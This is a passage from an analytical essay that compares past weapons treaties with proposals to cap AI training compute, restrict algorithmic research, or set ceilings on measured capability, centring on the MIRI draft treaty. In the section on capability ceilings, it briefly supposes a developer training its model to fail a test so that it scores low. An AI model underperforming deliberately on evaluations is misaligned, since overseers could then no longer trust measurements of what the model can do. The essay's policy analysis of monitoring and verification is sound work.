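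He also gave reasons to doubt that a lead is worth its cost. A technology usually improves quickly at first and then more slowly, so the leader must spend more and more to stay equally far ahead. Copying usually costs less than inventing. Gessert and Cover likewise found the American interest in quality limits ambiguous because the United States wanted to keep its lead. They thought the case for a limit improved if the lead was likely to disappear anyway.

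MIRVs were a test of this argument. At the SALT talks in 1970, the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, with on-site inspections. It had already flight-tested its own, so the ban would have stopped the Soviet Union before it learned to make them work. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on producing and deploying them but not on testing them, which would have let it catch up. Neither accepted the other's terms. The Soviet Union deployed MIRVs by the middle of the decade, and within a few years American planners worried about them more than about any other weapon.

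Dudzinsky and Digby thought the United States might find limits that combined quality with quantity more acceptable than bans on a category of performance. Most of the treaties that governments signed limited both. Gessert and Cover suggested banning the production of advanced tank armour, mainly to save money. No government adopted the ban, and by 1980 the United States was producing the M1 tank with such armour.

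Foster thought one kind of quality limit could enforce itself. If two governments ban an obsolete weapon, one that cheats wastes its own money, and each gains an excuse to overrule officers who want to keep the weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, came close to being such a ban. The United States had already given up biological weapons because it saw little military use for them. But a ban like this enforces itself only if both sides agree that the weapon is useless, and the Soviet Union secretly enlarged its programme after signing, as President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

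### Whether politics decides

Some scholars consider all of these obstacles secondary to political ones. Gessert and Cover found that political factors had been the most powerful and persistent obstacles since the nineteenth century. Gallagher, in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, argues that judgements about adequate verification depend on prior beliefs about a rival's intentions, which evidence cannot settle. She adds that treaty opponents often present political objections as technical ones. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification matters only once both sides are willing in principle to make a deal.

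Trachtenberg (2025) goes furthest, arguing in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States calls stable. The Cold War treaties are evidence against such a general claim, since the Soviet Union and the United States also had opposed aims and still kept their caps on warheads per missile.

Politics explains when limits began and ended. Japan left the naval treaties because it wanted parity, and the Reagan administration's refusal to ratify SALT II made Moscow less willing to discuss complaints about the treaty. But politics cannot easily explain why the same government obeyed one clause and broke another. Japan respected the limits on gun calibre while falsifying the weight of the ships carrying the guns. The Soviet Union stayed within the caps on warheads while testing the SS-25. Relations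 between the parties were the same for both clauses in each case, so the difference must lie in what the clauses limited.

Political support also helps explain why some quality limits were possible. Maurer argues that successful treaties have usually served several purposes at once. In his account, the Nixon administration's ABM Treaty appealed to people who wanted disarmament, a stable balance or an American advantage.

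### Quantity limits that failed

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited each of the two Cold War alliances to 20,000 tanks and set similar ceilings on artillery, other armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, all of which inspectors could count. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, amid disputes over NATO's expansion and Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova, and withdrew in 2023. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists the treaty with the INF and Open Skies treaties as agreements that made East-West relations more predictable before governments abandoned them.

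The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe failed because of politics, not poor measurement. It divided Europe between two alliances, one of which dissolved in 1991, and its ceilings soon fitted the continent's politics badly. New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, because US-Russian relations collapsed over Ukraine. Limits on numbers are easier to check, but governments leave them for the same political reasons as any other limits.

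### When a quality limit lasted

The quality limits that held had several features in common:

- Outsiders could observe the limited feature without the owner's help, and it changed in steps larger than their measuring error. A gun had a 14-inch bore or a 16-inch one, and a missile released ten warheads or eleven.
- Exceeding the limit took a long time or required a visible test, so rivals could respond before the change affected the balance.
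- The limit roughly matched what the parties already had. The caps on warheads mostly followed the numbers that each side had tested, while START II's ban on multiple warheads would have forced Russia to rebuild its force and never took effect.
- Every country able to build the weapon had accepted the limit. The 14-inch gun limit lapsed because Japan refused it.

These conditions help limits last more than they make them useful. A limit can last and still achieve little if an unrestricted weapon does the same job, as submarine missiles did the job of the MX. The ABM Treaty came closest to being both lasting and useful. Its ban on mobile and space-based defences lasted thirty years, and for most of that time no other technology offered a nationwide defence.

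Thirteen limits are too few to prove any of this, and they are not independent cases, because the United States took part in all thirteen and Moscow in eight. Coe and Vaynman say the arms races they studied account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the races important, but the number of negotiations is still small. Their theory also rests partly on the same episodes as these conditions.

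Selection bias probably makes quality limits look better than they are. Negotiators seldom sign rules they expect they can't check, so the table has no row for accuracy or laboratory research. The conditions also tend to occur together. A battleship's guns were easy to see, slow to replace and no larger than the guns already in service, so we cannot tell from the naval record which of these facts preserved the limit.

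"None proven" is also weaker evidence than "none", as the mistaken American study of 1968 on the naval treaties showed.

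## How better algorithms weaken a cap on computing power

Training compute is a stand-in for a model's capabilities, as a ship's weight was for its fighting power in the naval treaties. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. They would rather limit what a trained model can do, but they limit the number of operations because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. Such a cap does not limit algorithmic progress, much as SALT II did not limit missile accuracy.

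Researchers measure that progress through a quantity called effective compute. The definition in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter article from an AI research organisation, amounts to

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A training method's efficiency is measured against the methods available at a chosen starting date. A method has an efficiency of 2 if it produces an equally capable model with half the FLOP. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years a fixed cap of C FLOP allows developers to train models that would have taken C × g^t FLOP at the starting date. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If g is 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would prevent developers from training an equally capable model for one year.

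### How fast efficiency has grown

The most cited value of g is 3. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered published results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which they could use about 231. For each one they knew the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training text D, and how well the model predicted the words in standard collections of text. They fitted a formula in which the prediction error shrinks as N and D grow:

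error = A / N^α + B / D^β

They also assumed that better methods increase the effectiveness of each parameter and each word of training text at a steady yearly rate. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text, so the two growth rates add. For example, if effective model size and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

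The team's central estimate was a doubling every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7. The 95 percent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which puts g between 1.8 and 6.3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a large body of text. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) had found a doubling about every nine months for image recognition.

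Other methods give similar estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, compares the 8-month figure with a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of a factor of about 4 a year, and with a factor of about 3 from *Price of Progress*, Gundlach and others' study of the falling price of using AI models.

This agreement offers limited reassurance because the figure from Ho and colleagues assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given moment, which is clearly false. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. A recalculation with updated data gave the same central estimate of 3 but a wider range, from 1.5 to 64.

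In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other co-authors took a different approach. They scored models on an index that combines many tests, estimated how much extra compute raises the score within three families of Llama models, and attributed the remaining improvement to better methods. This gave a g of 6, with a range of 2 to 50 across the model families. The estimate of compute's effect used only 12 models, which helps explain the wide range.

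The Epoch AI article gives its author's best guess for g as 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50. Unlike the 2024 figure, this estimate includes training after the main run. One direct comparison suggests a lower g of 2 to 5, because gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as the much older GPT-3 but scores far better on a broad test of knowledge.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

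The highest estimates measure only how quickly the compute needed to match a certain level of performance falls once one model has reached it. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, compared 80 models released between 2023 and 2025, using an index that averages ten tests. At each of 13 levels on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model to do so.

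The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels with better data fell 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60. The individual lines ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and a critical commenter on the post took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. Developers may also have tuned newer models to do well on the tests. Taking other evidence into account, Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year.

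| Estimate | What it covers | g | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5 | 1.4 to 10 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and others, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI article, author's guess | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, measured | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 30,000 at single levels |
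| Scher, overall guess | Catching up | 20 | 2 to 200 |

Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the goal is attainable and can often copy the method. It can also train on a stronger model's output, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. A laboratory at the frontier has no stronger model to distill, so distillation reduces the compute needed to reach known capabilities but does not raise the best result that a given amount of compute can produce.

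Under a cap, progress would probably follow the catch-up rate first and the frontier rate later. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the parameters of many of them. Laboratories that obeyed the cap could learn from these models, so the catch-up rate would apply until small models matched the old large ones. After that, the cap would prevent anyone from training a larger model to learn from, and progress would slow to the frontier rate.

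The first phase could be short. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher forecast that somebody would match it with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP by 29 September 2026. The critic forecast 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The two disagreed about the method, but both expected that within a year a capability that had needed almost four times the proposed cap would need much less than the cap.

### Sixteen chips

The MIRI draft would let anyone keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, without inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculated that such a cluster, working at half its peak speed, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level above which a training run would need approval, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins. The delay serves as the safeguard because few people would run such expensive chips for two years to train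 one illegal model.

If g is 3, after three years a model of the same capability takes 1/27 as many operations, or 3.7 × 10^22, and the 16 chips can train it in 27 days. The next table repeats the calculation for higher rates. Its last column gives the time until the model needs only 10^22 FLOP, at which point anyone could train it legally without telling the authorities.

| g | Training time after one year | Training time after three years | Years until the run needs no approval |
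|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 244 days | 27 days | 4.2 |
| 6 | 122 days | 3.4 days | 2.6 |
| 10 | 73 days | 18 hours | 2.0 |
| 20 | 37 days | 2 hours | 1.5 |
| 60 | 12 days | 5 minutes | 1.1 |

The bottom rows are unrealistic as three-year forecasts because they extend catch-up rates measured over about two years into a period when there would be no stronger models left to copy. Even in the top row, little of the original safeguard remains.

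The draft would let the treaty's technical body lower the thresholds, and its director could do so immediately for up to 30 days if delay would be dangerous. But the authorities would have to shrink the permitted cluster as well as the cap. To preserve the two-year wait after three years at a g of 3, they would have to limit owners to 0.6 of an H100. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit would equal about two to six such PCs.

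Enforcement gets harder as clusters shrink. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. They chose a threshold of 16 chips partly because a lower one would be even less practical. Efficiency can also jump suddenly, which would give less warning than steady improvement. They cite an estimate that the Transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress if efficiency triples each year. For these reasons they would also restrict research on algorithms.

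### Whether a cap would slow the algorithms too

The arithmetic above assumes that g stays the same after the cap takes effect. The main argument against that assumption is that finding better algorithms takes compute. Researchers need large experiments to learn which ideas work, and some ideas may save a lot of compute only in large models.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the second possibility by training small models with and without the main improvements of recent years. Most of the improvements made the models less than twice as efficient, and all those tested gave less than a 10-fold gain together. They estimated from other studies that the remaining improvements multiplied efficiency by less than 10. These figures imply that small models became at most 100 times more efficient, while the trend found by Ho and colleagues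 implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two changes that help more at larger scale. The first was the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one step at a time. To reach a modest level of accuracy, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer. At a higher level it needed 29 times as much, and the team extrapolates a factor of 77 at the compute levels of 2017. The second was Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88 percent of the gains the team could reconstruct.

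Epoch AI reports the Transformer's advantage as 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Thirty times as much compute made the advantage about four times larger, so the advantage grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.42. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. By this rough calculation, measured efficiency would have risen 1.8-fold a year (4.1^0.42) even without new discoveries.

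A cap that stopped the growth of training runs would remove that part of g. If g was 3 before the cap, it would fall to about 1.7, so the cap would still erode, but much more slowly. After three years, sixteen H100s would need about five months to train the model in the example, instead of 27 days.

The evidence for this is thin. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most about 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, and they did not test better training data or training after the main run. According to the Epoch AI article, better data and larger scale both matter, but capabilities kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data probably explains more easily. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is also higher than the largest scale in the team's reconstruction, so the two big improvements would still work under it.

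The argument about experiments has similar limits. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Laboratories under a cap could not test such improvements at the largest scales. But a cap on the size of each run does not limit the number of runs. Under the MIRI draft, anyone could make as many runs below 10^22 FLOP as their chips allowed, unless the research itself was banned.

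Automated research could weaken the compute constraint further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* raises the concern that AI systems might improve AI software in a self-reinforcing loop, so that limits on hardware would no longer prevent very rapid progress. The Epoch AI article considers this less likely than its author first thought, given how much past progress depended on scale, but still gives about a 15 percent chance that efficiency would rise 100,000-fold in one year once AI systems do the research. A cap of 10^24 operations would then permit what now takes 10^29.

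### Gains after the main training run

Developers also improve models after pre-training, for example by training them to reason through a problem before answering. Few companies publish how much compute this takes, so estimates are rough. According to Epoch AI, one such technique usually improves a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and the gains of early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests were equivalent to about a 10-fold increase.

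The MIRI draft therefore sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect. The 16 uninspected chips would need only 73 days to reach it, even with no progress in algorithms. Someone who had downloaded a powerful older model could secretly break this limit far sooner than the limit on new models.

Some gains don't involve training. Reasoning models do more computation for each answer, which a cap on training compute does not cover. Scher considers the extra cost minor for dangerous uses, citing a study in which AI models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The draft's cap also does not cover better prompting methods, since these leave a model's parameters unchanged. The technical body would monitor such methods in case one made an old model much more capable.

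## Proposals to limit AI algorithms or capability directly

A compute cap becomes less effective as training methods improve, so some people have proposed restricting the methods as well, or limiting what a finished model can do. The most detailed proposal is the MIRI draft treaty, and compute thresholds are only half of its design. Scher and colleagues released it in November 2025 and published it in the proceedings of IASEAI, an AI safety conference, in July 2026.

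The draft treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead it as the first members of an Executive Council that decides only by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the treaty's technical body.

### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need permission. The developer would have to submit all its code and an estimate of the total operations, and give access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors would be present at the facility, and either could refuse permission. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body could examine saved copies of the model and order a pause. It could also grant exemptions for safety tests, medical technology or self-driving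 vehicles, even above 10^24.

The approved list would freeze the methods that developers use in the permitted range. It would also help detect forbidden research, since an unlisted technique in a submitted run would be evidence of it. Nobody would review the code for runs below 10^22 operations.

Article VIII applies to the research itself. It defines four kinds of "Restricted Research":

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute it requires;
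- ways to train AI on scattered computers outside the monitored facilities, or to evade the thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body would class each activity as Controlled or Banned. Governments would have to monitor and report Controlled activities, and no country could fund, host, teach or publish Banned research. The director's 30-day emergency power over the thresholds would also cover the boundaries of these categories. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

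Article IX covers enforcement. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and handle reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track where they work now, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

Scher and colleagues think a research ban could work because few people can do the research. They counted 2,708 contributors to six published models and estimated that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the number with basic technical knowledge is in the millions or tens of millions. They accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed.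 In a seminar talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) said that checking compliance with the ban "looks pretty hard" and called it one of the plan's weak points.

The rules for surprise inspections are also flawed because, as the article is written, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. A government that suspects a secret project can ask for an inspection, and the suspected country must grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council must agree by consensus, and those two countries are its first members. If they used their vetoes, each would have to rely on its own intelligence services, as the superpowers did under SALT.

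### A broader version and a vaguer one

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its website has a draft treaty with a wider *Article VIII*, where Restricted Research includes any improvement to the methods behind leading models that would raise their capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also includes training methods designed for consumer hardware and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The article has no exemption for particular applications. *Article IX* of the draft would let officials monitor former researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their jobs.

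The website's version would restrict work that lets an existing chatbot run on half the electricity, since that makes AI more efficient to use. The conference version probably would not, because the work neither raises the chatbot's abilities nor reduces the compute needed for training.

The conference version uses the words "significantly" and "dramatically" without defining them. SALT I used "significantly" for increases in the size of missile silos, and the delegates needed a separate understanding that it meant more than 10 to 15 percent. A silo's dimensions can be measured, but nobody can state in advance how much a new training method will improve models, especially if it helps more at larger scale.

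### The precedents

Scher and colleagues cite precedents as evidence that governments can adopt such measures, but do not claim that similar measures will work for AI. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 in support of their numerical thresholds, arguing that numbers prevent disputes over the meaning of words. The treaty's 150-kiloton limit did not prevent disputes, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to estimate explosive yields from seismic signals.

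They also cite the Washington treaty as an example of a limit set below the existing maximum, and write that its limits on displacement forced navies to scrap dozens of capital ships. The scrapping came from the limits on each fleet, while the 35,000-ton limit on a single ship exempted ships already afloat. Like that limit, the MIRI draft would exempt what already exists, leaving in use the models that developers had already trained above 10^24 operations. Its limit on further training of those models is a tenth of the main cap, much as the Washington treaty let navies add 3,000 tons, about 9 percent of the maximum, to an old battleship.

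The closest precedent for the research ban is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. The government sued *The Progressive* magazine in 1979 to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A milder precedent, for tracking researchers' jobs, is the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

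Encryption may be a better guide, because private companies wanted it and its methods were easy to copy. The United States restricted encryption exports under its arms-export rules, which treated encryption as a military article, but gave up most of that control in 1996. Biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed to avoid some dangerous experiments on recombinant DNA, but they were restricting their own work and expected to resume it once they understood the risks.

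Scher listed several ways in which AI differs from the weapons that treaties have covered. Private companies build it, the same abilities make it useful and dangerous, and not everyone sees it as dangerous yet. He compared the roughly $10 billion market for ozone-destroying chemicals when governments restricted them with the chipmaker Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion. The figures measure different things, but they suggest that much more money is at stake with AI. One difference favours a treaty, because a government that built an uncontrollable superintelligence would endanger itself too, and so would have less reason to cheat if it believed in the danger.

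### Miotti's treaty and the calls of 2026

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems above 10^24 operations and regulating those above 10^21. The treaty would not restrict research. It defines "algorithmic improvement", but none of its articles forbids such improvement. Instead, a conference would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, because dangerous systems are expected to need less compute over time.

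Miotti's draft bans possession and use as well as development. By now that would make dozens of existing models illegal, including some that people have downloaded and no government could recall. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues converts to 16-bit ones, so a training run at Miotti's limit would come to about twice the MIRI limit. The naval powers also measured ships' tonnage in different ways before they agreed on standard displacement.

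In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), Anthropic committed to the first step and Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. Like the auditors in the MIRI draft, the evaluators would work inside the laboratories, but at the company's invitation. None of the three steps limits compute, capability or research.

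Two weeks later, after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The next exchange is due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel and dialogue resemble the hotline in Miotti's treaty and the first stage of MIRI's plan, which covers transparency and confidence-building. They do not limit training or research.

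### Vague boundaries and bans on outcomes

In an online discussion of the MIRI draft, a reader asked what category of research could cover the dangerous work without banning everything else. One of the draft's authors replied that they did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII.

The reader had suggested some tests. Governments could require researchers to declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, or ban any system that works well when others copy it into a different field. The Transformer shows the difficulty with both. The first test would have allowed it because its inventors were working on translation, a specific task. The second would have caught it only after people had tried it on other tasks, by which time the method was public.

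A treaty could ban the resulting AI systems, which would avoid the need to define research. Miotti's proposed treaty would prohibit artificial general intelligence, defined as AI with human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not apply either definition to a model before it existed, and nobody could safely test whether a finished model met the second. Scher and colleagues therefore presume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits on training is an attempt to build superintelligence. In practice, their ban on superintelligence depends on the compute thresholds and the approved list.

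One ban based on a weapon's intended purpose has held so far. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently but does not limit a laser's power. Designers know whether they are building a laser to blind people, but a company that trains a general-purpose model does not choose a separate purpose for each ability the model acquires. Scher and colleagues worry that someone could create a superintelligence by accident.

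### Whether China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts would enforce a treaty on AI companies while China's ruling party made sure that Chinese companies ignored it. Since China is behind in leading models and chips, they add, it would gain from any rule that slowed everyone. They think inspection is nearly impossible. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would see no change in the country's stock of equipment. (By their own account, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that contains this argument.)

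The point about inspection is strong against a rule on how people use models, but much weaker against a rule on training, which needs many chips at once. Dodge and Hochberg want to deny China chips, manufacturing equipment and cloud services instead, and they describe how buyers have evaded existing export controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. If governments cannot track chips well enough for a treaty, they will have similar trouble tracking them for export controls. However, the United States and its allies can impose export controls without China's consent.

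Their history is also one-sided. They cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles treaty and Soviet violations, which were real, but the Soviet Union kept to the caps on warheads per missile. The MIRI draft also assumes that Americans and Chinese will each suspect the other of hiding chips, and it has both countries collect their own intelligence.

In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They do so because its civilian and military uses are deeply mixed and often identical, and because monitoring would expose military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel and require military AI to carry watermarks or run on distinct hardware, so that it can be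 recognised. This would help a treaty on weapons but would not stop research towards superintelligence, which can take place entirely in civilian companies.

### The cost to science

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They accept that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. The halt might last for decades, and would end only once conditions were met, such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

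They also concede that an authoritarian government could misuse powers to track researchers and monitor computers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument depends on their forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Readers who expect it soon may accept years of lost research to avoid it, but for those who think it is far off, the draft would impose large and certain losses to guard against something that may not happen.

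It would also be hard to keep these limits from hindering work on specialized models, because methods that make a medical model cheaper to train often work for general models too. Under the approved list, a laboratory training a medical model with 5 × 10^22 operations could not use a new method until the technical body had admitted it. Reviewers would have reason to refuse if they worried that the method would spread to general models.

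### Three weapon rules rewritten for AI

Each of the next three rules adapts one from the weapons treaties, but nobody has proposed them in this form. Together they cover the main ways a government might limit AI quality.

| Weapon rule | Rewritten for AI |
|---|---|
| SALT II allowed one new type of ICBM, with a 5 percent margin for changes to old types | Each country may train one new general-purpose model. Others must stay within 5 percent of an existing model in parameters, training text and compute |
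| The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles in a range of distances | No country may use a model that scores above an agreed level on an agreed test |
| The ABM Treaty banned field tests of mobile missile defences but left laboratory research free | No AI experiment may exceed 10^22 operations, and smaller ones are free |

### One new model

Suppose a country has an existing model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the formula 6 × N × D, training it took 9 × 10^23 operations. Developers could make these changes to it:

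| Change | Effect on the measured features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Better-chosen training text, same amount | None | Same model |
| New method that triples efficiency, same size | None | Same model |
| Extra training in reasoning | Compute up 4 percent | Same model |
| 6 percent more training text | Text and compute up 6 percent | New model |
| Half the parameters, same ability | Parameters down 50 percent | New model |

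The rule permits the change in the second row, which matters most. The retrained model would be as capable as one that had taken 2.7 × 10^24 operations under the old methods. If efficiency triples each year, a 5 percent increase in compute is worth only 16 days of progress, so inspectors would be preventing a small gain while a far larger one remained legal. SALT II similarly did not limit improvements in missile accuracy. The rule also forbids the harmless saving in the last row because, like SALT II, it limits decreases as well as increases.

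The margin would also be hard to check from outside. An observer might know how many chips a developer had used and for how long, but would have to guess how much of their capacity was in use. If the observer guessed 50 percent and the true figure was between 40 and 60, the estimate could be off by as much as a quarter, five times the margin. Inspectors with the developer's records could do better, but those records would also reveal the developer's methods.

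The exception for one new model would probably encourage the wrong design. Under SALT II, each superpower used its single exception on a ten-warhead missile, and a country allowed one new model would want it to be as large and general as possible. The MIRI draft instead tries to encourage narrow models for particular jobs. A government with several competing AI companies would also have to choose which of them could build the model.

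### A ceiling on measured capability

A ceiling on test scores would limit ability directly, so developers could not use better algorithms to get around it in the same way. But a score depends on the test set-up as well as the model. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9 percent with another harness that used features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in view.

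A treaty ceiling of 80 percent would have made Astra legal with one harness and illegal with the other on the same day. The 37-point gap between the two scores is too large to be chance, because on a test with 100 independent puzzles, luck would typically move a score of 63 percent by about 5 points.

The delegates at Washington solved a similar problem by defining standard displacement, and a treaty could define a standard harness. The foundation already treats the 62.7 percent figure as the one to compare between models. But standard displacement worked because fuel and boiler water add a predictable amount to a ship's weight, and nobody knows how much a better harness will add to a model's score. A test could show that a model exceeds the ceiling, but a low score would not prove that it stays below, because an engineer might later write a better harness, or a developer that wanted a low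 score could train its model to fail.

Lamberth and Scharre describe the same weakness in inspecting military AI, since a government can update its software after the inspectors leave. They suggest monitoring the software continuously or building the permitted functions into hardware. They also suggest limiting physical features that are easy to see and hard to change, instead of the AI itself. Governments worried about swarms of smart drones, for example, could ban all small armed drones, smart or not. For a model in a data centre, the visible features are the chips and the electricity, so following this advice would mean limiting compute.

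A ceiling would also need frequent revision. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5 percent when the test appeared in March 2026, and 30.2 percent by late July, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* and *Claude Opus 5* (both 2026). Once models score close to 100 percent, the test can no longer be used to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. The foundation did not claim that Astra's results made it artificial general intelligence, so even a nearly perfect score would not have settled whether Astra broke a ban like Miotti's.

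The main problem is that inspectors can measure a model's capabilities only after training. The MIRI draft reduces this problem by letting the technical body examine a model during training and stop the run. It uses tests as a warning, in addition to a compute threshold, so the tests don't need to be as reliable as they would if they set the legal limit.

### A ban on large experiments

A limit of 10^22 operations per experiment would be much easier to measure than the other two rules. An inspector's estimate could be off by a quarter and still distinguish a run at the limit from one of 10^24 operations, which is a hundred times larger. Large experiments also need many chips working together. Lamberth and Scharre note that controls on large-scale compute would work even if a few chips were smuggled, because the smuggler would still not have enough.

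But many important discoveries do not need large experiments. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, estimated that training its larger model took 2.3 × 10^19 operations, about one four-hundredth of the limit. Researchers under this rule could have found the Transformer and shown that it worked, but they could not have learned how well it worked at the largest scales. This matters because some of the biggest gains grow with compute. By the earlier rough calculation, if training runs stopped growing, the yearly efficiency gain would fall from about 3-fold to 1.7-fold.

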